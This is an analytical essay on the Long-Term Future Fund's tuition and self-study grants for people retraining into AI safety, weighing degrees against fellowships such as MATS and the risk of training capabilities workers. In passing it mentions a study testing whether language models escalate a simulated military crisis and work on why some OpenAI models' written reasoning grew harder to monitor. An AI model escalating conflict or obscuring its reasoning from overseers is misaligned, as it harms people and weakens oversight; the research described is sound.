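# Paying for machine learning master's degrees as a route into AI safety: the Long-Term Future Fund's tuition grants

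## What the fund has paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made mostly small grants, many of them to individuals, to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, chiefly from advanced artificial intelligence. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the use of evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The fund managers, who chose the grants, mostly worked part-time alongside jobs in AI research or running organisations. When the fund began, few others funded work on AI risk. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the managers closed it because by 2026 other grantmakers had set up large programmes of their own, including grants for career changes, and the managers had other work that they thought more useful. EA Funds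 has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

Many applicants wanted to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, but had trained for something else. Those who received grants included a software engineer, an academic philosopher and a doctoral-level mathematician. People changing fields in this way usually have to learn machine learning, the methods by which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. This learning, which people in the field call upskilling, takes months or years, during which they have to pay rent and may also have to pay university fees. The LTFF was an obvious place to ask for money, since it required no introduction and, from 2021, took applications at any time. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, lists the fund's grants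 for that period and gives reasons for some of them. It mentions scholarships for online courses and time for skill development among the things a grant could cover. Applications of all kinds rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

### Four kinds of education grant

The education grants in the payout reports include four clear types: degree tuition, fees for a single course, thesis support, and self-study stipends. The reports do not sort these grants by type.

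A degree tuition grant pays a university's fees and sometimes living costs. Andrei Alexandru, the software engineer, received $27,645 for the fees of a machine learning master's at Cambridge because he wanted to move into machine learning and eventually work on AI safety (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). The fund was already paying for doctorates by then, with grants of up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo's PhD at Cambridge (Long-Term Future Fund, *November 2020*, 2020) and $250,000 for Amon Elders's computer science PhD (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). It has also funded at least one undergraduate, a biology student who hoped to reduce biological risks and received $250,000 for four years of tuition, housing and meals at the University of California San Diego (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*).

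Some grants to students covered expenses other than tuition. Aryeh Englander's $100,000 replaced the salary he gave up when he went half-time at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to take a PhD. An Oxford doctoral student planned to spend $41,869 on home office equipment, meal replacements, a cleaning service and other ways of freeing up working hours. Neither grant is much evidence about whether a funder should pay tuition.

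The fund has also paid course fees, which are much lower than tuition for a degree. The student learns one subject and may get a certificate, but no degree. Mario Peng Lee received $4,785 for Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Professional Program, and Naoya Okamoto received $7,500 for a University of Illinois course in the mathematics of machine learning. An anonymous applicant received $1,400 to extend an online Udacity course in deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results. Together, the three cost about half as much as Alexandru's master's. In other subjects, the fund paid $6,557 for an economics course at Harvard, to make the applicant more competitive for graduate school, and $2,732 for an online public policy course for someone moving from machine learning into AI governance.

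Students who receive thesis support have usually enrolled already, and the grant pays for time to do the research. One anonymous student received $28,160 in November 2022 for an MSc thesis on the safety of language models. The payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists a six-month stipend of $25,907 for Matthias Dellago's master's thesis on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its answers by examining its internals. These grants are closer to research funding than to schooling. The fund could judge from the proposed topic whether the work bore on safety, which is harder with a year of general lectures and exams.

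Self-study stipends pay living costs while someone learns or does research outside a degree, and their size varies more than that of any other type of grant described here. Amrita Nair received $1,000 for three months in 2022. In the same year, an anonymous applicant received $110,000 for one year of upskilling in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting systems to pursue the goals people intend. That is about four times the price of Alexandru's master's. The gap is partly due to how the fund set its stipends. Bergal and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb, especially for new grantees, of offering roughly 70% of what the person would earn for similar work in industry. An applicant who could have been a well-paid engineer was therefore expensive to support for a year, even without tuition.

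Study and research overlap in this last group. Nathaniel Monson's $70,000 grant paid for six months of study under a University of Maryland professor, but his goals included solving an open problem in interpretability and drafting a paper proposal. Bilal Chughtai's $48,084 grant was for both upskilling and a supervised research project.

### The master's grants

Four known grants went towards a master's degree in machine learning or computer science, and a fifth is borderline. The table lists them alongside the machine learning courses and the master's theses.

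| Kind | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's | Andrei Alexandru | Machine learning, University of Cambridge | $27,645 | October 2021 |
| Master's | Shavindra Jayasekera | Machine learning and computational statistics, University College London (UCL) | $38,101 | October 2022 |
| Master's | Anonymous | Computer science, New York University (NYU) | $115,000 | August 2023 |
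| Master's | Gabriel Mukobi | Computer science, Stanford University | $40,680 | From September 2023 |
| Borderline | Anamarija Kozina | Expenses of a mathematics MSc with a minor in informatics, Technical University of Munich | $9,890 | July 2023 |
| Course | Anonymous | Udacity deep reinforcement learning | $1,400 | May 2022 |
| Course | Mario Peng Lee | Stanford AI Professional Program | $4,785 | July 2022 |
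| Course | Naoya Okamoto | Mathematics of machine learning, University of Illinois | $7,500 | April 2023 |
| Thesis | Anonymous | Finishing a master's thesis and starting AI safety research | $10,800 | February 2022 |
| Thesis | Anonymous | AI master's thesis and research in longtermism | $30,000 | September 2022 |
| Thesis | Anonymous | MSc thesis on language model safety | $28,160 | November 2022 |
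| Thesis | Matthias Dellago | Master's thesis on interpretability | $25,907 | October 2023 |

Kozina's grant is a borderline case because the degree is in mathematics, with computing as a minor subject, and because the money was to "help cover expenses" of transferring to Munich, which may or may not have included fees. It is also by far the smallest of the five grants.

The NYU grant, at $115,000, is larger than the other three master's grants combined, which total $106,426. The published summary describes it in one sentence, as money towards a computer science master's during which the student will pursue technical AI safety research. The summary doesn't separate fees from living costs, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to NYU's fees and how much to New York rents.

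Alexandru has the longest public funding record. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, had paid him to study AI on his own before he applied for the master's. The LTFF then paid his Cambridge fees, and in February 2023 it gave him another $11,300 for the computing costs of an interpretability project. The two other grants make it hard to credit what he did later to the degree alone.

### The share of spending

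Two of the four master's grants fall between May 2023 and March 2024, so that period is the best one for calculating master's grants' share of the fund's spending. Zhang and colleagues put the fund's payments in those eleven months at $5,363,105, across 141 grants. The NYU and Stanford grants total $155,680, or 2.9% of that amount. Including Kozina's grant raises the share to 3.1%.

If anything, the figure of about 3% overstates the spending. Mukobi graduated in March instead of June and did not need his whole grant. The fund had also recommended $6,290,550 in grants, more than it had paid out by the time of the report, and the two grants are 2.5% of that larger total. Nearly three quarters of the $155,680 went to the student at NYU. Without that grant the share would have been under 1%, so it is not evidence of a steady programme of degree funding.

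Master's students were not the only people whose universities the fund was paying in those months. Hunar Batra received $66,046 for a year's tuition and living costs on a computer science PhD at Oxford, and Cole Wyeth $50,000 for a PhD at the University of Waterloo in Canada, about two thirds of it for tuition. If these count alongside the three master's students, degrees took $281,616, a little over 5% of the total. Self-study took more. Twelve grants in the same report have study or upskilling for AI work among their stated purposes, and together they come to about $360,000, or nearly 7%, although several of them paid for research too. (The report's list also runs on into April 2024, past the end of its stated period. None of the eleven grants from that month was for a degree.)

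The share is smaller over a longer period. In the sixteen months to April 2023 the fund paid out $12.16 million, and the one known master's grant from that time, Jayasekera's, was 0.3% of it. All four master's grants come to $221,426, around 0.6% of the LTFF's lifetime grantmaking. The dispute over tuition is about a small part of the fund's spending, and outsiders have four clear cases from which to judge the results.

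### What the public record leaves out

The fund may have paid for more master's degrees than its reports show. Since 2021 it has let grantees choose whether it publishes anything about their grants; before that, it could refer people who objected to publicity to private donors. Bergal and colleagues count 52 grantees who opted out in the period to April 2023, with $1.41 million between them, and Zhang and colleagues count another 13, with $529,819, in the following eleven months. The reports give no purpose for these grants, which total about $1.94 million, nearly nine times the sum of the known master's grants. The shares given above cover only what the fund disclosed.

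Anonymous grants are less of an obstacle, because the reports still give the amount and the purpose. The later report lists 25 of them, including the NYU master's, the largest of the four master's grants. Because that grantee is anonymous, an outsider cannot look up whether the degree led to a job in AI safety, a job at an AI company, or something else. Linchuan Zhang, the report's lead author, has turned slightly against anonymous grants. They were originally meant to protect sensitive personal matters or dangerous information, and Zhang suspects that some grantees now ask for anonymity because having a publicly known funder is inconvenient. At least one other fund manager disagreed.

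The published totals are also rough. The report gives $790,251 as the value of its anonymous grants, but the 25 individual amounts it states add up to just over $1 million. Some of the money may not have been paid out when the total was calculated, or the April 2024 grants may be included in only one of the figures. A discrepancy of that size is a reason to treat the 3% as approximate.

A grant's stated purpose can be too vague to show that it paid for a degree, even when the grantee's name is public. Zhang and colleagues explain that applicants usually wrote these short descriptions themselves when they applied. Jayasekera's entry in the 2023 report, "Research in machine learning and computational statistics", resembles the title of a UCL master's, Computational Statistics and Machine Learning, though it reads like a research stipend. Other entries may also refer to degrees. In January 2022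 Paul Colognese received $13,000 as an "Educational scholarship in AI safety", and an anonymous applicant received $3,000 to "study and gain a background in technical AI". Either sum might have gone on course fees, rent, or part of a degree.

The primary source for individual grants is EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025 by all of the organisation's funds, including the LTFF. It can be used to check the 2021 and 2022 cases and to look for master's grants from before 2021 or after the spring of 2024, but it also omits the 52 grantees who opted out of the 2023 report. For the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds plans quarterly reports that count private grants in the totals even where the database omits them. The breakdowns announced so far are by cause area, grant size and impact, so a master's degree funded by a private grant would be hard to identify.

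## What a degree gives that self-study does not

A master's student learns machine learning through lectures, exercises and exams, works to deadlines under a supervisor, and leaves with a qualification that employers and universities can recognise without testing the holder themselves. The year also puts the student near other researchers, and enrolment usually gets foreign students a visa to live there. Someone on a self-study stipend can learn the same material at home but has to find the rest elsewhere. They may find some of it at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. When the LTFF's managers assessed a master's application in 2023, they used MATS graduates as their benchmark.

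### The Mukobi grant

That application came from Gabriel Mukobi, whose $40,680 grant for Stanford began in September 2023. The LTFF has published more of its reasoning about this grant than about any other master's grant. Zhang and colleagues describe him as a strong candidate. He had a 4.0 grade average as a Stanford undergraduate, and had already taken six graduate-level courses and done difficult research internships in AI alignment. He had also founded and led the university's student alignment group.

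Some of the fund's managers doubted the research Mukobi proposed, which was technical work meant to help with AI governance. They did not treat this as decisive, because the grant was mainly for building his skills and career. They were also unsure how much good it did to fund master's degrees at all. Without settling that question, they compared him with marginal MATS graduates, the ones only just strong enough to fund, and preferred him. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at working out his own direction and staying motivated.

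This praise for Mukobi would have supported a stipend for studying alone just as well. If anything, a self-motivated person needs a university's structure less. The managers' other reasons do concern the degree. They thought a master's student ran lower personal risks than an independent researcher, since universities tend to offer company and some protection for mental health, and they thought this applied more to a master's than to a PhD. Mukobi also knew Stanford already, and the credential would help him if he went on to a PhD or into policy. However, he might get less direct mentorship in alignment than MATS graduates who receive grants to extend their projects.

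Mukobi produced several new publications, which drew favourable press coverage, and got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. He finished early, leaving part of the grant unspent. His profile at the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI's *Gabriel Mukobi*, lists a policy brief about a simulated wargame that tested whether language models would escalate a military crisis. On his own site, Mukobi describes himself in 2024 as a research fellow at RAND, a policy research organisation, who is about to start a PhD at Berkeley.

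It is unclear how much of this the degree caused. Mukobi already had the grades and research experience that PhD programmes look for. Three of the four papers he highlights went to workshops at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2023, three months into the grant. On Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, he described his summer research as nearly finished and almost ready to submit to conference workshops, so some of the work probably came before the grant. He also told the fund that its money let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs, so without it he might well have taken the same degree with less free time. His case alone can't show the degree's effect, because that would require a comparison with someone equally able who didn't take one.

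### What became of the other master's students

Alexandru worked in financial technology for four years before going to Cambridge. His dissertation there was on the inductive biases of shallow neural networks, meaning the kinds of solution that networks with few layers favour when the data would allow several. The LTFF's later grant for an interpretability project suggests that he moved towards safety research, as he had planned. In an undated profile on Product Hunt, a site for new software, he calls himself an AI safety researcher and says he works as a research engineer on evaluations of language models. This is weak evidence because he wrote the profile himself and names no employer.

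Jayasekera already had a master's in mathematics from Cambridge when he took his master's in machine learning at UCL. He is now in the third year of a PhD at Imperial College London and Oxford. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models make predictions from examples in their prompts. Its method separates the uncertainty that more examples would remove from the uncertainty inherent in the task. Such work could make models more reliable, which is useful for both safety and business.

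Three of the four known master's grantees stayed in AI research, two of them by way of a PhD. The fourth, the NYU student, is anonymous. That is a good record, but all three had studied computer science or mathematics before the fund paid for their degrees, so it is hard to tell how much those degrees added, especially for Jayasekera, who already had a master's.

Self-study can also work. Jay Bailey, whose background was more professional than academic, received an LTFF grant in 2022 to learn AI alignment. Five months later he had been invited to spend two months in Berkeley doing full-time research with MATS, sooner than he could have finished a master's. But this is one grantee's account, written after his plan had worked.

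### Teaching and supervision

The teaching is the easiest part of a master's year to replace. *AI safety technical research*, a careers guide from the charity 80,000 Hours with parts that date from 2023, points beginners to free university lectures on mathematics and deep learning and to ARENA, a curriculum in the engineering side of AI safety. It also includes a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team for would-be research engineers, which anyone with a computer and enough time can try at home: reproducing a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours.

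The guide's main advice about machine learning master's degrees is to choose a research master's, because most of the others mainly prepare students for industry. It recommends an internship in a machine learning research group even more highly. In *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a facilitator of BlueDot's AI safety courses calls a degree "the second-class option" after a fellowship. The facilitator argues that degrees take a long time and that students have to sit through lectures on things that don't matter to them. But the facilitator still considers a degree "much better than nothing" and a master's a better use of time than a PhD, and adds that students can live on their loans while they work through ARENA in the background.

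Supervision is harder to get for free. In summer 2026 MATS offered 12 weeks with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, along with a research manager for each fellow. Few master's students can expect a supervisor who works on AI safety full-time. But a master's lasts most of a year or more, and MATS rejects most applicants. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, about 2,200 people applied that summer and about 120 received offers, or one in 18. For most applicants, the alternative to a master's is therefore a less selective programme or studying without a mentor.

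MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at well-known laboratories, institutes and non-profits. Some were slow to find such work. Of the scholars who stayed on in spring 2024 to extend their projects, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing. By December 2024, a third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 17% had not found a job and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so.

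These results don't show that a mentored programme can replace a degree, because many MATS fellows have both. In a 2024 survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 40% of respondents had a master's as their highest degree and another 20% had a PhD. MATS reports that 48% of its winter 2023–24 scholars were in the middle of a degree. When asked what they might have done that winter without the programme, 24% mentioned alignment research without a mentor and only 13% mentioned taking classes. A programme lasting a few months can fit into or after a degree, and having a master's may help someone get in.

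A degree has a clearer advantage for someone who needs to move to another country, because a student visa normally lasts as long as the course. A self-study stipend covers rent but doesn't come with the right to live in London or California, and a 12-week programme allows a short stay at most.

### What employers ask for

Recent evidence on hiring gives little support to the master's as a credential for most AI safety jobs. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations recommended ways to train. The programmes that came up repeatedly were all courses and fellowships, with BlueDot's courses first and MATS third. Several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI to be hired. They made an exception for technical research, which the LTFF's master's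 students were mostly preparing for.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about technical research. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to letters from professors because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A shortage of senior researchers explains these preferences, because an organisation with nobody free to train newcomers wants proof that they can work with little help.

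MATS has a stake in this finding because it supplies the kind of reference its interviewees wanted, and its write-up summarizes impressions without giving counts. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a compatible answer from more than ten hiring managers, who wanted a strong track record, built through either years of work or a few impressive projects. BlueDot also has a stake, since it needs to fill its courses. Job advertisements should be a more neutral source. Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) found that research was the most common skill, wanted in 43% of postings, ahead of policy at 24% and software engineering at 21%. But the data record skills but not qualifications, so they cannot show how many of the jobs require a master's.

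In the MATS interviews, some organisations said three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, which supports the case for a longer course. A master's student who writes a thesis with a known safety researcher could get a longer trial and a reference that employers trust. With any other supervisor, the student may get a reference that employers discount.

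The credential matters more to people who want to lead research. Adam Gleave, then an LTFF fund manager, made this argument when the fund gave Chad DeChant $90,000 to finish a computer science PhD at Columbia University on getting AI agents to report accurately on their own actions. DeChant had changed advisers to pursue the topic, and his new adviser had no grant to support him. DeChant wanted to combine technical safety with policy and governance, and Gleave wrote in the December 2021 report by Bergal and colleagues that many of the relevant jobs require a PhD. DeChant was in his final year, so he needed only a fairly short period of support to finish the degree.

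Gleave's reasoning applies to a master's only where the master's helps someone get into a PhD. 80,000 Hours agrees that the vast majority of research leads have doctorates. It also warns in its guide that getting into a leading machine learning PhD probably requires publications, such as a first-author workshop paper and a conference paper as a more junior author, plus references from academics. A master's can lead to these, but so can a research job. The same December 2021 report lists a $19,020 grant for Benedikt Hoeltgen, who already had a master's, to spend ten months on safety research with a group at Oxford. Gleave expected the experience to help him get into a top PhD programme. The grant, which paid a salary, was less than half the size of Mukobi's.

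There is less evidence that a degree helps in policy work. The fund's managers believed a master's would help Mukobi do so, but the employers 80,000 Hours surveyed stressed one to three years of general policy experience, and those MATS interviewed wanted people who had worked in government.

A fellowship can itself serve as a credential. In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, reported in the same unsigned work on MATS admissions, 32 said the programme had improved their skills and 30 said it had strengthened their résumés. Another 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary, and alumni who had done well were probably more likely to reply.

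### What each route costs

In 2022 the LTFF gave three people $110,000, $96,000 and $60,000 to spend a year retraining for alignment research. Alexandru's Cambridge fees came to $27,645 and Mukobi's grant to $40,680, so the degrees seem to have cost the fund less than the retraining grants.

But those two grants were for tuition and left out rent and food, which are most of what a stipend pays for. For someone with the same living costs either way, a year of a degree must cost more than a year of self-study because it adds fees. The fund pays less for the degree only if savings, family, a loan or another funder covers living costs. This saves the fund money but favours applicants who have such help. The comparison is less certain for Jayasekera and the NYU student, whose grants may have covered living costs too.

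Not all self-study grants were large. The 2022 grants listed by Bergal and colleagues include $25,000 for Dan Valentine to spend 12 months moving into technical alignment research, and $14,000 for Luca De Leo to spend the same time on study and related projects. If Alexandru had also lived on $25,000, his Cambridge year would have cost about $52,600 in all, more than twice Valentine's grant but less than the smallest of the three big stipends.

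Much of the difference in cost arises because the fund usually starts from about 70% of industry pay when it sets grants for self-study. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, thought self-employed people should generally get 20% to 40% more, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. Students usually expect to live on much less. If the fund had paid people studying alone at a student's rate, self-study would usually have been cheaper than a degree.

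The cost of MATS is harder to estimate. In 2026 each fellow received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing money total $27,000, which is within $1,000 of Alexandru's fees, but that figure leaves out what MATS spends on staff. The program also lasts only 12 weeks, far less than a master's. MATS's donors fund it, so a successful applicant needs no tuition grant.

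### The argument from speed

Critics can also argue that there is no longer time for a degree. A master's takes one or two years, with applications due months before the course begins, and critics can claim that AI is meanwhile taking over the work for which the student is training. They must also assume that safety research is worth more if it comes sooner, because researchers have to influence AI systems before those systems become too powerful to correct, and that another route would get the same person to useful work earlier. If all of this holds, a year at university sacrifices valuable research time even when someone else pays the fees.

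The premise about AI has become much stronger since the LTFF made these grants. In MATS's late 2025 interviews, some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were starting to use AI agents that build entire software features on their own. Senior engineers got far more out of these tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code without questioning it, so the ability to check an AI system's work was becoming more valuable. The organisations interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and a student who began a two-year master's in autumn 2026 would graduate in that period.

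The premise that self-study is faster is weaker. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to allow about a year for learning and job hunting, which is no shorter than many master's courses. Compared with a one-year degree, self-study may save only the time spent waiting for the course to start and looking for a job afterwards. It saves much more compared with a two-year degree, or for someone like Bailey who learns quickly.

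Supporters of degrees can reply that a master's may remain useful even if AI agents can do the programming it taught, because a PhD programme or a government department may still ask for one. The MATS interviewees expected research taste and strategic judgement to become more valuable as AI systems take over routine work. A thesis gives some practice in both, but so does a good fellowship.

How well this reply works depends on what the credential is for. It can be useful in a policy job as soon as the student graduates. A PhD takes another four to six years, so someone who starts a one-year master's in autumn 2027 and then does a PhD would finish between 2032 and 2034. 80,000 Hours argues that forecasts of AI progress should not weigh much in the choice to do a PhD, because the forecasts are very uncertain, personal fit matters more, and a PhD student can do useful research along the way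 and drop out if time turns out to be short. That argument applies fairly well to a research master's, and Mukobi published during his, but it applies much less to a master's that consists mainly of lectures and exams.

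## Whether the training feeds AI development

A master's in machine learning teaches much the same skills whatever the student plans to do with them. Someone who can train a neural network, run experiments on it and follow the research literature can look for dangerous behaviour in a model, but can also do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able. AI companies pay well for capabilities work. People who think AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up consider it harmful, and worry that a fund that pays for the degree to reduce the risks from AI may be training someone who will increase them.

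### Three routes to harm

A student could do harm before graduating if their own research speeds up AI. The LTFF's managers have discussed this risk, though in connection with a research grant of $40,000 to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn their work on activation steering into academic papers. Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding to the signals inside the network while it runs. Zhang and colleagues wrote that better steering could make models more commercially useful and so speed up the development of more capable ones. They had the same concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model. The managers had "frequently found it difficult to reason" about whether to fund such work, but Zhang guessed that they had been right to fund this project.

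A beginner's thesis is unlikely to advance the field much, but some safety research is meant for AI companies to use. Scott Viteri received $10,000 for computing to develop a training technique that rewards considerate behaviour, in the hope that OpenAI or Anthropic would adopt it. A better-behaved model is usually a better product too, so the more useful the research is, the harder it is to separate its effect on safety from its effect on AI development.

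A graduate may also take a capabilities job. In the 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka explained that he tied stipends to industry pay partly because he feared that "lots of top talent would just go into industry" if they were much lower. A stipend can reduce that risk while it lasts, but a tuition grant ends at graduation, just when the student has become more attractive to employers.

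Graduates could end up in capabilities work without losing their good intentions. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, largely in the belief that the company would make sacrifices to avoid the risks of AI. Zarkesh started in reinforcement learning research, training models to operate computers, and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh left in 2026, partly from doubt that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh argues that employees who believe their company is more careful than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead.

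Finally, the applicant may have feigned an interest in safety to get the fees paid, which worried Asya Bergal, a former chair of the fund. The fund might detect this by asking careful questions at the application stage, but it is much less likely to detect that a sincere applicant will change course two years later.

The managers have not claimed that their grants avoid all of this. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, several managers discussed whether donors could be sure that the fund would not pay for work that did more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues summed them up as "unable to provide strong assurances", though Zhang guessed that those who replied were gloomier than the fund's typical manager. The managers' comments were about the fund's work in general. Their published account of Mukobi's grant does not mention capabilities work, so applying the worry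 to degrees goes beyond what they wrote there.

### A test for a single grant

A grant does good only if

**(rise in the chance of safety work × its value) > (rise in the chance of capabilities work × its harm) + value of the grant's cost spent elsewhere**

Each rise is the chance with the grant minus the chance without it. A funder can treat a thesis that speeds up AI development as a short period of capabilities work. If an applicant never meant to work on safety and never does, the left side is zero and the grant fails however small it is.

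In this example, one unit of value is a year's work by a safety researcher who only just deserves funding. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a question session hosted by Zhang (2023), one of the fund's managers put the cost of such a researcher at about $100,000 a year. A $40,000 master's grant therefore uses money that could have funded 0.4 units.

The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose the grant raises the applicant's chance of a safety career from 30% to 45%, and of a capabilities career from 20% to 30%. Both can rise because the applicant might well have stayed in an unrelated job without the degree. If a safety career is worth 10 units, the expected benefit is 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 units. The table shows how the result changes with the harm of a capabilities career.

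| Harm of a capabilities career | Expected harm | Harm plus cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | +1.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 |

The grant breaks even when a capabilities career does 11 units of harm, slightly more than the good a safety career does. The grant's size matters less here, since halving it would improve each result by only 0.2. Size matters more for a grant as large as the NYU student's $115,000, which would break even at 3.5 units of harm.

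Doubling the rise in the chance of capabilities work would have the same effect as doubling the harm from that work. A funder can learn something about the chances by following graduates' careers, but nobody can observe how much danger one engineer adds. In the 2023 question session, a manager asked rejected applicants, "Please don't work on capabilities in a scaling lab", meaning a company that builds ever larger AI models. The same manager was "far from certain" that working at such companies brings catastrophe closer. The harm is so uncertain that the example's result could fall anywhere in the table.

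### If the applicant would have enrolled anyway

A supporter of tuition grants can reply that the applicant would have taken the degree anyway, using savings or a loan, so the fund has not created a capabilities worker. If that is true, it removes most of the grant's harm but also most of its benefit, because the same degree would have led to the same safety job without the fund's money.

In the example, with harm at 10 units, the grant gains 0.5 units before its cost if the applicant would otherwise not have gone to university. If there is more than a one-in-five chance that the applicant would have enrolled anyway, the expected gain falls below the grant's cost of 0.4 units. With harm at 5 units, the grant still covers its cost if that chance is as high as 60%. Replying that applicants would have enrolled anyway therefore counters the objection that the grants do harm, but not that they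 waste money.

Even a student who was certain to enrol gets some benefit from a grant, such as the time Mukobi gained by not taking part-time jobs. A graduate with less debt may also find it easier to accept a safety job that pays less than industry. That would make safety work more likely without making the graduate any better at capabilities work, so it is a stronger argument for paying such a student's fees than anything taught on the course.

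### Where trained people go

MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni work on AI safety or security. If so, at most 20% do capabilities work, and some of that 20% may instead be studying, unemployed or in unrelated jobs.

The share could well be higher among master's students, because their classmates will often be applying to AI companies, whereas MATS selects people for safety research. But the LTFF also looked for a commitment to safety, and its managers preferred Mukobi to a marginal MATS graduate, so its grantees resemble MATS alumni more than machine learning students in general do.

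None of the three master's grantees whose later work is public appears to have gone into capabilities work, although Jayasekera's research on uncertainty has commercial uses. Three people are too few to establish a rate. Even if half of all such graduates went into capabilities work, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of three chosen at random had done so.

The fund also gave Gerold Csendes $8,200 to move from capabilities work to safety. This is the easiest case for the formula, because the grant lowers the chance of capabilities work and so turns the harm term into a benefit. But people who already work on AI capabilities have usually learned machine learning, so of all applicants they least need a master's in it.

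### Safety jobs at frontier laboratories

The 80% figure includes alumni at well-known AI laboratories. Some critics would not count all of them as successes, because they think safety staff at the companies building the most powerful AI help speed up a dangerous race. People funded by the LTFF have taken such jobs. Zhang and colleagues believe that Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders, a tool for identifying the concepts a language model represents internally.

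The dispute became more heated in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed with him and said Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time key staff who were staying endorsed the warning in public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

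A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argued that the companies' safety efforts do too little to slow the race and sometimes conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, since staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he also described how he had once convinced himself that others would fix the dangers in time, because he wanted to continue work he loved. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

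Safety staff have left for similar reasons. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are.

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* just after OpenAI had dismissed them from safety jobs. They fear that their former colleagues no longer know which disagreements or outside contacts could get them fired. If they are right, insiders have less influence than defenders of these jobs suppose. But Korbak's own work at OpenAI shows that inside access can be valuable. He helped investigate why the written reasoning of some OpenAI models had become harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact during an inquiry into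 a security incident.

Joe Carlsmith had already answered many of these objections when he left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he thinks the company probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer is unusually well placed to set safety standards, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He admits he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He also argues that a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, so the company's record does not settle whether working there does good. To people who would rather restrain the companies from outside, he replies that a slowdown gives time for safety research, which somebody has to do.

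Carlsmith accepts that his job at Anthropic could bias his views, restrict what he says and add to the concentration of safety researchers at one company. He was better protected against the first two risks than a new master's graduate would be. He had spent nearly seven years working on AI risk at Open Philanthropy and had published many of his views before he joined. He had also agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about most subjects, which few people can negotiate for a first job.

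Yair Halberstadt's argument in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) applies better to beginners. Halberstadt argues that if a safety-minded person turns down an alignment job, the company will hire someone equally skilled who does not care about the risk of extinction. If companies can replace people so easily, one more trained engineer helps them little, and a tuition grant does little harm even when the graduate goes into capabilities work. But the grant also does less good, because the graduate's skills add nothing that the next candidate's would not. The only remaining benefit is the graduate's better judgement about which problems to study and when to object.

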